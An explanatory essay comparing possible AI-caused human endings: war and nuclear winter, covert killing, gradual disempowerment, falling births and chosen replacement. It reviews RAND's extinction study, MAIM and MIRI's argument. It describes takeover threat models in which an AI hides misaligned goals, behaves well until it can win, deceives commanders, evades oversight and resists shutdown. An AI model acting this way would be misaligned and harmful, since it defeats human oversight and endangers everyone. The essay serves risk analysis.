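# Would humanity's end at the hands of AI be quiet? Violent, covert, slow and chosen endings compared

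## What would make an ending quiet

Experts disagree about whether human extinction from building or using AI systems is a serious possibility. Many leading technologists signed an open letter in 2023 that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but other research leaders think extinction is highly unlikely, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*.

Much of that argument is about how likely the end is, but people who agree that AI could end humanity may still disagree about how it would happen. Some expect a war, or mass killing in plain view. Some expect a misaligned AI (a system whose aims differ from what its developers and users intended) to kill everyone at once, before anybody could fight back. Others expect people to lose their place in the economy and the state gradually. Humanity might also dwindle because people stop having children, or deliberately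 step aside for machines. And some writers think people would survive, whether or not they stayed in charge.

"Quiet" can mean several different things, so using it for every ending without a war is imprecise. "Extinction" and "catastrophe" also have several meanings.

### Extinction, catastrophe, takeover, disempowerment

Human extinction means that no living humans remain, though some forecasting studies use a looser threshold and count a world with a few thousand survivors as extinct. Even that threshold would be hard for a disaster to reach. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the disaster would have to remove virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. It would also have to defeat people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Secrecy is one way to do that, and slowness may be another.

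The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord says it can take three forms: extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia.

So a catastrophe can leave people alive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to hold the whole world for good. She also argues that extinction need not be a catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is dying out too early. And if some other kind of being took our place, AI included, the loss might be small from an impartial point of view, provided the newcomers were intelligent and could feel. (Plenty of people would reject the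 impartial point of view here.)

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built or run them. This would not necessarily lead to extinction, since the AI systems might keep people alive. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for example if two countries' automated weapons destroyed both populations.

People are disempowered when they can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. A takeover would disempower them at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could also happen without a coordinated seizure of power, as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state. It might not even feel like a loss. In the paper's milder version, people stay wealthy in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks.

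### Three meanings of "quiet"

An ending could be quiet because nobody carries out a mass killing, or because there is no visible struggle and perhaps no warning. It could also be quiet because it happens slowly rather than on one terrible day.

These vary independently, and engineered pandemics show how. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from earlier work by Gopal and colleagues. In the "wildfire" scenario, disease knocks out food, water, power and policing as it spreads. In the "stealth" scenario, an agent with a long incubation time reaches most of humanity before causing symptoms. Both involve death on an enormous scale, but only the wildfire gives people an emergency to respond to while the infection is still spreading. (Gopal's team offered both as routes to the collapse of civilisation, which is some way short of extinction.)

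Five endings cover most of the ground.

War would be the loudest of these endings. Its worst effect might be nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. One modelling team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, while another team predicts less soot and milder effects. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats.

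A covert simultaneous killing would work more like the stealth pandemic, with preparations that nobody notices and deaths that come close together.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a story of slow loss of livelihood, in which solar panels and machine infrastructure replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. This is a case of industrial expansion, the growth of machine-run industry until it takes the land, energy or climate that people need to live. Nobody in the story sets out to exterminate humanity, but some people rise up violently, and the machines kill them as pests.

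Falling births could end humanity without anyone being killed. The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. At a rate of about 2.1, called replacement fertility, each generation replaces itself. If the rate stayed below that for good, the population would keep shrinking even if nobody died early.

An ending in which people agree to be replaced by AI would depend on successionism, the view that such a replacement would be acceptable or good. People who held this view might simply live out their lives without having children.

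| Ending | Mass killing? | Warning or struggle? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and nuclear winter | Yes, by weapons and then famine | Both | Days for the attacks, years for the famine |
| Covert simultaneous killing | Yes | Neither, if the plan works | Days or weeks, after hidden preparation |
| Slow loss of livelihood | Perhaps not on purpose; hunger does most of it | Plenty of warning; some struggle likely | Years to decades |
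| Falling births | No | Long warning, no enemy to fight | At least a lifetime, probably centuries |
| Agreed replacement | No, if everyone really agrees | Open debate; struggle if some refuse | Perhaps a lifetime or more |

The covert killing is quiet in only one sense, and it is about as violent as an event can be. Falling births are quiet in all three senses, although anyone who reads population statistics would see the decline coming. That warning would have no date or culprit. People who study AI risk put more hope in a warning shot, a visible but limited AI disaster or failed takeover that alerts people before it is too late. The slow endings might produce decades of evidence without any such event.

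The livelihood row is the least certain of the five. It could belong with the violent endings or the peaceful ones, depending on how hungry people act and how the machines respond.

### Bostrom's bangs and whimpers

The best-known classification of endings divides them differently from this table. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which the research group Convergence Analysis believes introduced the term "existential risk", sorts disasters into four classes. Three of them rely on the idea of posthumanity, by which Bostrom means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours.

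- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- Crunches: human life goes on in some form, but it can never develop into posthumanity.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it achieves only a very small part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually, irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a tiny fraction of what it could have had.

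The names come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper", and from the title of the philosopher John Earman's book on general relativity.

Bostrom's term "whimper" covers more than a species petering out, which may be what people who borrow the word have in mind. His main example is the erosion of values through competition. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so natural selection would move much faster among them than among animals. Suppose some of these minds spend part of their resources on things like play, which he calls hobbies, while others spend everything on growth. The hobbyists fall behind. If property rights hold up almost perfectly, they keep what they own but become a smaller share of the whole. If property rights fail, they may die out. He suggests that a single decision-maker at the top,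 such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, could tax the others to keep the hobbyists competitive. When property rights hold, nobody dies, but the outcome may still count as a whimper if enough potential is wasted.

His other example is an alien conquest. If humanity had already spread between galaxies, hostile aliens would need a very long time to destroy it. He classifies endings by their speed rather than their violence, so he counts this one as a whimper too.

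Bangs can be nearly silent. In one of Bostrom's examples, we ask a superintelligence, an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing everyone, including the person who asked the question, without a war. In a footnote, Bostrom rates the kind of war shown in films, a conventional one between humans and robots of roughly human ability, as extremely improbable.

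He also offers a reason why the film version comes so easily to mind. People tend to find a future plausible when it resembles plots they know, which he calls "good-story bias". Humans beating back an invasion makes a better film than everyone dropping dead without warning. This is a fair reason to distrust our intuitions about robot wars, but it doesn't favour slow endings, since the dull story he had in mind was a sudden one.

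### Slow does not mean undramatic

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses that at first seem to describe a loud ending and a quiet one. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Liu, Lauta and Maas make a related point in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, where they argue that it is unhelpful to concentrate on explosive catastrophes that could kill everyone at once.

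The accumulative path can take years and still end as loudly, on the three tests in the table, as any decisive ending. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have wrecked public debate, and surveillance and insecure household devices are everywhere. None of this is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, riots follow, and people who no longer trust anything they see or hear cannot organise repairs. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

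She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good argument that trouble would spread, but a weaker one that nobody anywhere would recover, and weaker still that nobody would survive. The scenario therefore makes a stronger case for catastrophe than for extinction.

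Ord's definition seems to rule out the accumulative path. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, he treats a catastrophe as a single event, not a combination of events that is bad in sum, and says an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". She reads this as describing a sudden cataclysm.

But a decisive moment need not be dramatic. Convergence Analysis collects other remarks by Ord that support this. He dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst harm comes much later. He also says that merely locking in the present state of civilisation could qualify as a catastrophe, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may do permanent damage. Greaves likewise places most of the loss in the long future after the event. She says the direct harm would also be large by normal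 standards, but is not the main reason for calling the event an existential catastrophe. She adds that if we define catastrophe by how things actually turn out, people living just after a seemingly permanent dictatorship took over could not be certain that one had happened.

Part of the dispute is therefore about words, since an accumulative collapse also has a point of no return, even if nobody could date it. The rest is about whether the cause would be one machine or many interacting failures, which affects how to respond. Kasirzadeh thinks a decisive risk calls for central control of the kind used against nuclear proliferation, while an accumulative risk calls for many bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find.

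### What the definitions leave out

Some authors exclude certain quiet endings from the start. Critch and Tsimerman write about omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, and expressly set aside infertility and declining birth rates because killings are more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. ÓhÉigeartaigh frames his review around what could kill everyone. Both choices are reasonable, but they affect which scenarios get included, so a majority of violent scenarios in such works is weak evidence that humanity's end would be violent.

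Bostrom leaves a gradual loss of fertility off his list of bangs because he thinks it too unlikely to end humanity. He thinks it similarly unlikely that people will one day decide to stop reproducing, as supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope. He adds that if it really were better not to exist, such an ending should not count as a disaster, though a mistaken decision to die out still would.

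Ord is less willing to treat consent as decisive. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, he sorts permanent dystopias by whether none, some, or most or all of the people living under them want them. One of his examples of the "desired" kind is a world where we deliberately replace ourselves with something much less valuable than we realised, such as machines that cannot feel. Such a catastrophe might involve no spike in deaths, and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* adds that perhaps nobody who lived through it would recognise it as a catastrophe.

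Suppose humanity goes extinct when the last humans die of old age, having happily left the world to their machines. Critch and Tsimerman would not count this, because nobody killed anyone. Ord would call it an existential catastrophe if the machines feel nothing. Greaves might not call it one if the machines feel as much as we do.

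## The view that the end would be violent and visible

States have gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger, and advanced AI could quickly make one country or company much stronger. AI also runs in large data centers that an enemy can find and bomb. If armies leave their decisions to machines, people may not have time to stop a fight once it starts. Human fear could therefore lead to a violent end even if no AI is misaligned.

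In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think a race between the United States and China towards superintelligence could go wrong in three ways: the rival gets there first, the race causes a war, or everyone loses control of the AI. Of these, only the war would necessarily be violent and visible.

Critch and Tsimerman have written some of the most detailed stories of how such a war might end in omnicide. They wrote them for people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask "But how?", and they present them as possibilities rather than forecasts. They sort the stories by intent into five categories. The first is unintentional omnicide, in which nobody meant to kill anyone, as when machine industry crowds out farming. The other four are omnicide intended by a state, by an institution such as a company, by a few individuals, or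 by AI itself. An event that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on this list.

Critch and Tsimerman count it as intentional omnicide if a country sets out to destroy one enemy and ends up destroying humanity, even if nobody wanted that result. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer whose bomb also kills bystanders has murdered the bystanders too.

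In the story about individuals, people who want humanity dead rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until they have worked out the problems, then carry it out. That attack could come as a surprise, whereas in the stories about states and companies, events build up in public for years.

### Automated retaliation between states

The story about states begins with a decline in trade. Robots become good enough to run mines, factories and farms, and solar power gets cheaper, so countries need each other less. Each government starts to treat the others as expendable, expects the same in return, and prepares for war. The preparations raise tensions, which lead to more preparations.

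Drones then replace soldiers. Governments promote this as a way to save lives, since machines would fight machines. People command the drones at first, but AI is better at controlling tens of millions at once and gradually takes over command.

During negotiations, leaders who want to look tough tighten their defence rules and program them directly into the drones. If a foreign force crosses one of these red lines, the fleet attacks immediately. The automatic responses are so aggressive that each one crosses one of the other side's red lines and sets off a larger attack. Leaders who try to reverse the escalation find it difficult and look weak at home. The conflict grows into a world war that kills almost everyone, and the machines keep fighting as the people they were defending die out.

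Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union once built a system, known as the "dead hand", to automate launch decisions. Several countries have since assured others that they will keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall's team doubts that every nuclear power would do so. Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. An AI making launch decisions could miss something a person would grasp at once, or an enemy could manipulate it, and leaders might trust it too much in a crisis.

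AI could also make it harder to judge who would win a war, because a government can't measure an enemy's AI capability as easily as it can count its missiles and planes. Two countries might then go to war, each believing it had the advantage.

Nuclear peace depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that AI could undermine this ability. If AI showed a country where all its opponent's weapons were, the country could try to destroy them with much less risk of retaliation. Every nuclear power would have to allow for such an attack, so each would keep its weapons closer to launch and take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

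The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. AI might also help countries monitor arms control agreements, and it might be less likely than a frightened president to misread the other side's actions. These are good reasons to doubt that a first strike would work, but weaker reasons to expect peace, because a government that wrongly fears a first strike may still fire early.

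The story is therefore reasonably persuasive about how a war could start and why it might be hard to stop, but it contains much less about how the fighting would reach people in places of no military interest.

### Companies against governments

In Critch and Tsimerman's second war story, robotics companies fight the governments that are supposed to regulate them. By 2029, privately owned robots mine the materials and run the factories that make more robots. The companies no longer need the outside economy, and they have enough machines to defend themselves.

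Governments feel threatened but can't agree on what to do. One political party sides with the companies and another with the existing military, and legislatures stall. Employees begin to see their employer as a better protector than their country. Those who still trust the government resign, so the remaining workforce is more hostile to it.

Then foreign spy drones enter a company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. The company's government sends in the police. The executives, afraid for their lives and freedom, launch a secret cyberattack on the government to distract it and make it more eager to fight the foreign enemy. The government traces the attack and responds with military force. Robotics companies elsewhere see this as a terrifying precedent, and civil wars break out in many countries at once.

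One company secretly develops a biological weapon and a vaccine for its staff. When a government attacks another company, the first company releases the weapon, hoping to trade the vaccine for its own safety. The negotiations fail, and most people die over the following months.

The most convincing part of this story is how the workforce changes, because it needs no villain and no new technology. Its ending is less convincing as an account of extinction, because the company wants somebody to bargain with and vaccinates its own people. Even if everything else went wrong, a group of healthy people with an army of robots would survive. That would count as omnicide, which includes the death of *almost* all humans, but not as extinction.

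### Strikes on data centres

A war could also begin because one country tries to stop another from building superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain why a government might do this early. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.)

Suppose country A is close to building a very powerful AI. If A loses control of it, the AI may endanger everyone, including A's rival, country B. If A keeps control, it may gain weapons that let it dictate terms to B. Either way B's survival is at risk, and the danger grows with A's lead. B therefore has a reason to disable the project before that lead becomes decisive, while an attack would still work.

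Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". They describe a ladder of measures that a rival could take, starting with spying on the developers and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting the AI's training data or making the chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical attacks on the data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

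Country A couldn't easily protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, which would give rivals more time to sabotage it.

They support the argument with two cases from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show that governments and philosophers can contemplate preventive war, but also that they can decide against it, since neither attack took place.

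*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a way to keep the peace. If every country expects rivals to sabotage a dangerous project, none should bother to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack would mean. But a threat only deters if the other side believes it, and somebody may eventually have to carry it out. Rendall and colleagues make the same complaint about nuclear deterrence, arguing that governments treat it as if it will work forever even though it is almost certain to fail in the long run.

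Rendall's team gives several reasons to doubt that a country would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop the programme. The two leading countries in AI also both have nuclear weapons, so either would be risking its own destruction to stop something that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

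Data centres have already become targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size. Analysts in Kahn's (2026) *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* saw it as a sign of a new kind of war. The attack shows that such buildings are not off limits, but it differs from the case Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because Iran was also hitting other targets in the Emirates, and the Emirates have no nuclear weapons to reply with.

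People might also fight the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the two sides could fall into the same trap as rival states. People would fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI would expect people to shut it down, and each would have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Such a fight could be a real contest only while the AI was still weak enough to lose.

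### From burning cities to famine

Any of the wars between states could become nuclear, and a nuclear winter might follow. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study by the US National Academies that Congress requested, traces the steps from one to the other.

The heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite things kilometres away. The blast wave knocks down buildings and starts more fires, though it can also blow some out. If a city contains enough fuel and the weather is right, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose strong column of hot air carries soot upwards.

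How much the soot affects the climate depends largely on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, where the air gets warmer with height and so hardly mixes vertically, soot can remain for years, spreading around the world and blocking sunlight. The land cools quickly and rainfall changes within about two weeks. The oceans cool more slowly, but they may stay cold for decades after the smoke has cleared. Damage to the ozone layer would also let in more ultraviolet light.

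Crops would then fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Fishing could not make up for the lost harvests, because life in the sea would suffer too. In the worst cases, the light available there for photosynthesis would fall by up to half.

Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 how many people would starve. They used United Nations data on food production and considered changes such as people no longer raising livestock. They found that more than 5 million tonnes of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost every country, and that cutting food waste would not help much.

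The smallest war modelled, with about 100 weapons, would produce five million tonnes of soot. CBS News reported that this war would kill 27 million people directly and that famine would kill another 255 million within two years. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* gives a range of 5 to 47 million tonnes for a war between India and Pakistan, depending on how many weapons they used and how many cities burned. Such a war could kill more than 2 billion people in total. In the largest case, a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, 4,400 weapons would produce 150 million tonnes of soot and kill 360 million people directly. More than 5 billion would then starve.

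These famine figures assume that international trade stops and that every survivor gets just enough to eat. In reality, some people would hoard food while others went without, which could raise the death toll. Governments might also keep some trade going, which would lower it.

Even the worst of these cases would leave a billion people or more alive, and some places would do much better than others. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a 2025 study of how the New Zealand city of Palmerston North might feed itself, uses estimates from Xia's team for the country's crops. New Zealand would still harvest about 92% of its normal yield after the smallest war and 39% after the largest. Losing three-fifths of the harvest would be a disaster, but New Zealand would still be growing food. (It would also need fertiliser, water and people who know how to farm.)

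Xia's estimates may be too high if Reisner and colleagues, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites, are right about the soot. The two teams disagree about what burns and how the smoke rises, and there are few good ways to test either. Cities now contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings. Rain might also wash out much of the soot before it gets high enough to last.

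The National Academies did not settle the matter. Their committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the death toll of any war. It found that uncertainty grows at each step, from the choice of targets to the behaviour of hungry people. It recommended that different teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists do. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the panel presenting the study wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the full range of possible outcomes.

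The committee questioned the assumption, common in earlier studies, that each country would fire its whole arsenal. It thinks about half is more likely. Its example of a large war involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia's largest case. Halving the number of warheads would not necessarily halve the cooling, because once the smoke is thick enough, adding more may block little extra sunlight. The study also left out radioactive fallout, so it does not cover all the harm.

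### RAND's attempt to kill everyone on paper

Even if a nuclear war would leave survivors, perhaps AI could kill everyone with another weapon, or with several. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes many of the report's conclusions.

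The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats that people often call existential. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

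They considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear launch. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people in charge with propaganda about an enemy or false technical signals. Or it might gain control of the systems without permission. The team took some of these dangers seriously but found no plausible way for any of them to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to irradiate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, which small mammals survived.

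Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer's arithmetic shows how much a disease would have to achieve. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so if a disease killed 99.99% of them, one person in 10,000 would survive:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 people

Each additional nine in the percentage of people killed divides the number of survivors by ten. At 99.999%, about 82,000 people would be left, and at 99.9999%, about 8,200. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even killing 99.9999% might not cause extinction.

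A total like this can make humanity's survival look either more or less likely than it is. If the survivors were scattered at random, a city of a million would have about 100 of them and most villages would have none. They would have to find food and each other as society collapsed around them. But the calculation is based on the disease reaching everyone. An island that closed its ports in time would keep its whole population, along with its farms and boats, and would have a much better chance than the same number of people spread over a continent.

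The RAND team thinks an attacker using several diseases could probably kill close to 100% of the people it reached. Isolated communities would be the main difficulty, since the attacker would have to find and kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

The third threat, global warming, produced the most surprising result. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because some people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report describes this as a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis,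 although the team could not determine exactly what part AI would play.

The most convincing threat in the RAND study is extreme warming from heat-trapping gases, which involves no battle. Somebody would have to make the gases on an enormous scale while hiding their purpose. People might well notice the heat before it killed them, but by then the gases would already be in the air.

### Four things the AI would need

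RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed with any of these methods:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any of these would fail. The team also found that none of its scenarios could cause extinction by accident. If that is right, the drone war and a war over data centres would probably not cause extinction, because nobody fighting in them wants everyone dead.

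The claim about intent is too broad if applied beyond the three weapons. A superintelligence could kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, like the calculating machine in Bostrom's example, and this is the danger that worries Rendall and colleagues most. RAND studied AI as an attacker, so its work is of little help in judging the risk of unintended harm.

Present-day AI falls well short of the list. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which says that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Much of this overlaps with RAND's list, but Axios leaves out the ability to survive without human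 maintainers. The omission makes sense because an AI could take control while people still ran its power stations, and would have to manage alone only if it then killed them.

### The case against RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objects that RAND's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Choosing three methods to test means guessing what something much cleverer than we are would do.

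This is true, but hard to act on. A commenter on the article replied that even a superintelligent AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious way to refute RAND would be to describe a strategy that would work. The Observatory doesn't describe one in any detail. Perhaps no person could, but then the argument depends on how much we think intelligence can achieve, and RAND's calculations have little bearing on that.

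Its other main objection, a better one, is that people who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, a little over 0.01% of the population. An AI might likewise need to kill very few people to take control, and fewer still if it could manipulate the news or hire people to help. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

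The Dutch comparison is weak in one respect, because the Dutch surrendered to an enemy whose occupation most of them could expect to survive. People who believed that an AI meant to exterminate them would have less reason to surrender, although the AI could lie about its plans. But the broader point doesn't depend on this comparison. RAND asks how an AI could kill a world full of people who are free to isolate themselves, seek shelter and fight back. After a takeover, people might not be free to do any of those things.

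Another commenter defended RAND, saying it had deliberately limited its study to methods that could kill everyone. That description is fair, but it means RAND's scepticism applies to a single large attack, not to everything an AI might do after winning.

The Observatory also thinks the full report is more worrying than Vermeer's summary. The report describes deception of nuclear commanders and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, but does not call them existential, largely on the grounds that people would survive one nuclear winter. Vermeer himself says extinction by AI is "not absurd".

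### Finishing the job

RAND and the Observatory disagree about how much danger we are in, but both think that a spectacular disaster would probably leave survivors, and that extinction would require something that continued after the disaster. Vermeer says that even once society had started to collapse, an AI would have to take further action to kill everyone. The Observatory says that an AI in control could take that action at any time.

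At present it is hard to see how an AI could keep running without people. According to the RAND report, if a pandemic killed most people, the infrastructure that AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down". Nobody would be there to repair the power lines or replace broken parts, so an AI that attacked too early would destroy itself. A war over data centres could have a similar result, since it would destroy the AI first.

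Critch and Tsimerman's stories deal with this by having robots run mines and factories before the drone war begins, so a government's machines could go on replacing their losses after its citizens were dead. The robotics companies have the same ability. Capable robots matter more to this question than a larger nuclear arsenal would, because they could spend years searching for communities that had isolated themselves.

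Once in the atmosphere, long-lasting greenhouse gases would keep warming the planet without any machines to maintain them, which may be why RAND found them a more plausible cause of extinction than nuclear weapons. People who had stored food or found somewhere to grow it might survive a nuclear winter, but they might not survive a thousand years of heat.

Several smaller disasters might also combine to cause extinction. The RAND report suggests that a disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered. It adds that a small remaining population could later die out in a natural disaster that billions of people would have survived. An extinction that began with a highly visible war could therefore end with an unrecorded event, such as a harsh winter.

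Critch and Tsimerman's story about intentional killing by AI has the same two parts. Two AI systems announce that they have taken over the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people accept them as a new government, others refuse, and a war between the two groups kills a large part of humanity. The AI systems' side wins, and the AI systems make life pleasant for the survivors. The AI systems then build an economy that needs no human workers. The survivors don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate, and when the economy is ready, the AI systems use them for raw materials.

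## The view that everyone would die suddenly, without a fight

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, AI systems win a war and kill the survivors later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a capable enough AI would kill everyone without fighting a war. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has spent two decades studying how to control advanced AI. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally.

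MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay that both men reviewed, predicts that a superintelligence with the wrong goals "will not offer a fair fight". It would stay hidden, or make itself indispensable, until it could strike decisively or reach a position that nobody could challenge. It might prepare several takeovers at once, since only one would have to work. On this view, a real battle between people and such a machine would happen only if the machine had made a mistake.

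MIRI compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Stockfish plans feints and captures pieces to win, without needing to hate anyone. MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat people who might switch it off in much the same way.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has seven premises:

1. Companies will build superintelligence, which will far surpass people at everything, including science and war.
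2. It will pursue long-term goals persistently and find ways around obstacles, because an AI needs this ability to do long and difficult work.
3. Its goals will differ from those its developers intended, because they can train and test its behaviour but can't check what lies behind it.
4. Almost any such goal will give it a reason to get rid of people, who use resources, could switch it off and could build a rival.
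5. It will behave well until it can win, because people would retrain it or shut it down if they knew its aims.
6. Nothing that happens before then will lead people to stop it.
7. When it acts, it will succeed.

The first four premises explain why people would die, and the other three explain why they would die without a fight.

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), adds a reason for the AI to kill everyone. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching all of them closely enough to prevent it.

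MIRI's case that the AI would succeed rests mostly on speed. As a minimum, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, so MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can work and multiply much faster than anything on a human scale. Growth by doubling is also easy to miss. A quantity that doubles thirty times grows about a billionfold, but after twenty-five doublings it is still only 3% of its final size.

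Concealment may be the easiest part of this scenario. MIRI says that even fairly unintelligent people can usually act nice until they get a chance to seize power.

The form of the ending depends most on the sixth premise, that nothing stops the AI earlier. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether a takeover would succeed, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The answer to the last question largely determines whether the end would come as a surprise.

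MIRI expects some warning signs. It thinks the first AIs that plot against their developers will do it badly, so some observers will conclude that such plotting is harmless. If developers then reject AIs whose thoughts look dangerous, they may end up with AIs whose dangerous thoughts they can't see. A sudden end could therefore still follow many early warnings if people didn't act on them.

### Two stories of a hidden takeover

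In the book's scenario, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video of the story, quotes many of the details. Galvanic has Sable work on math problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips at once. Sable does most of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

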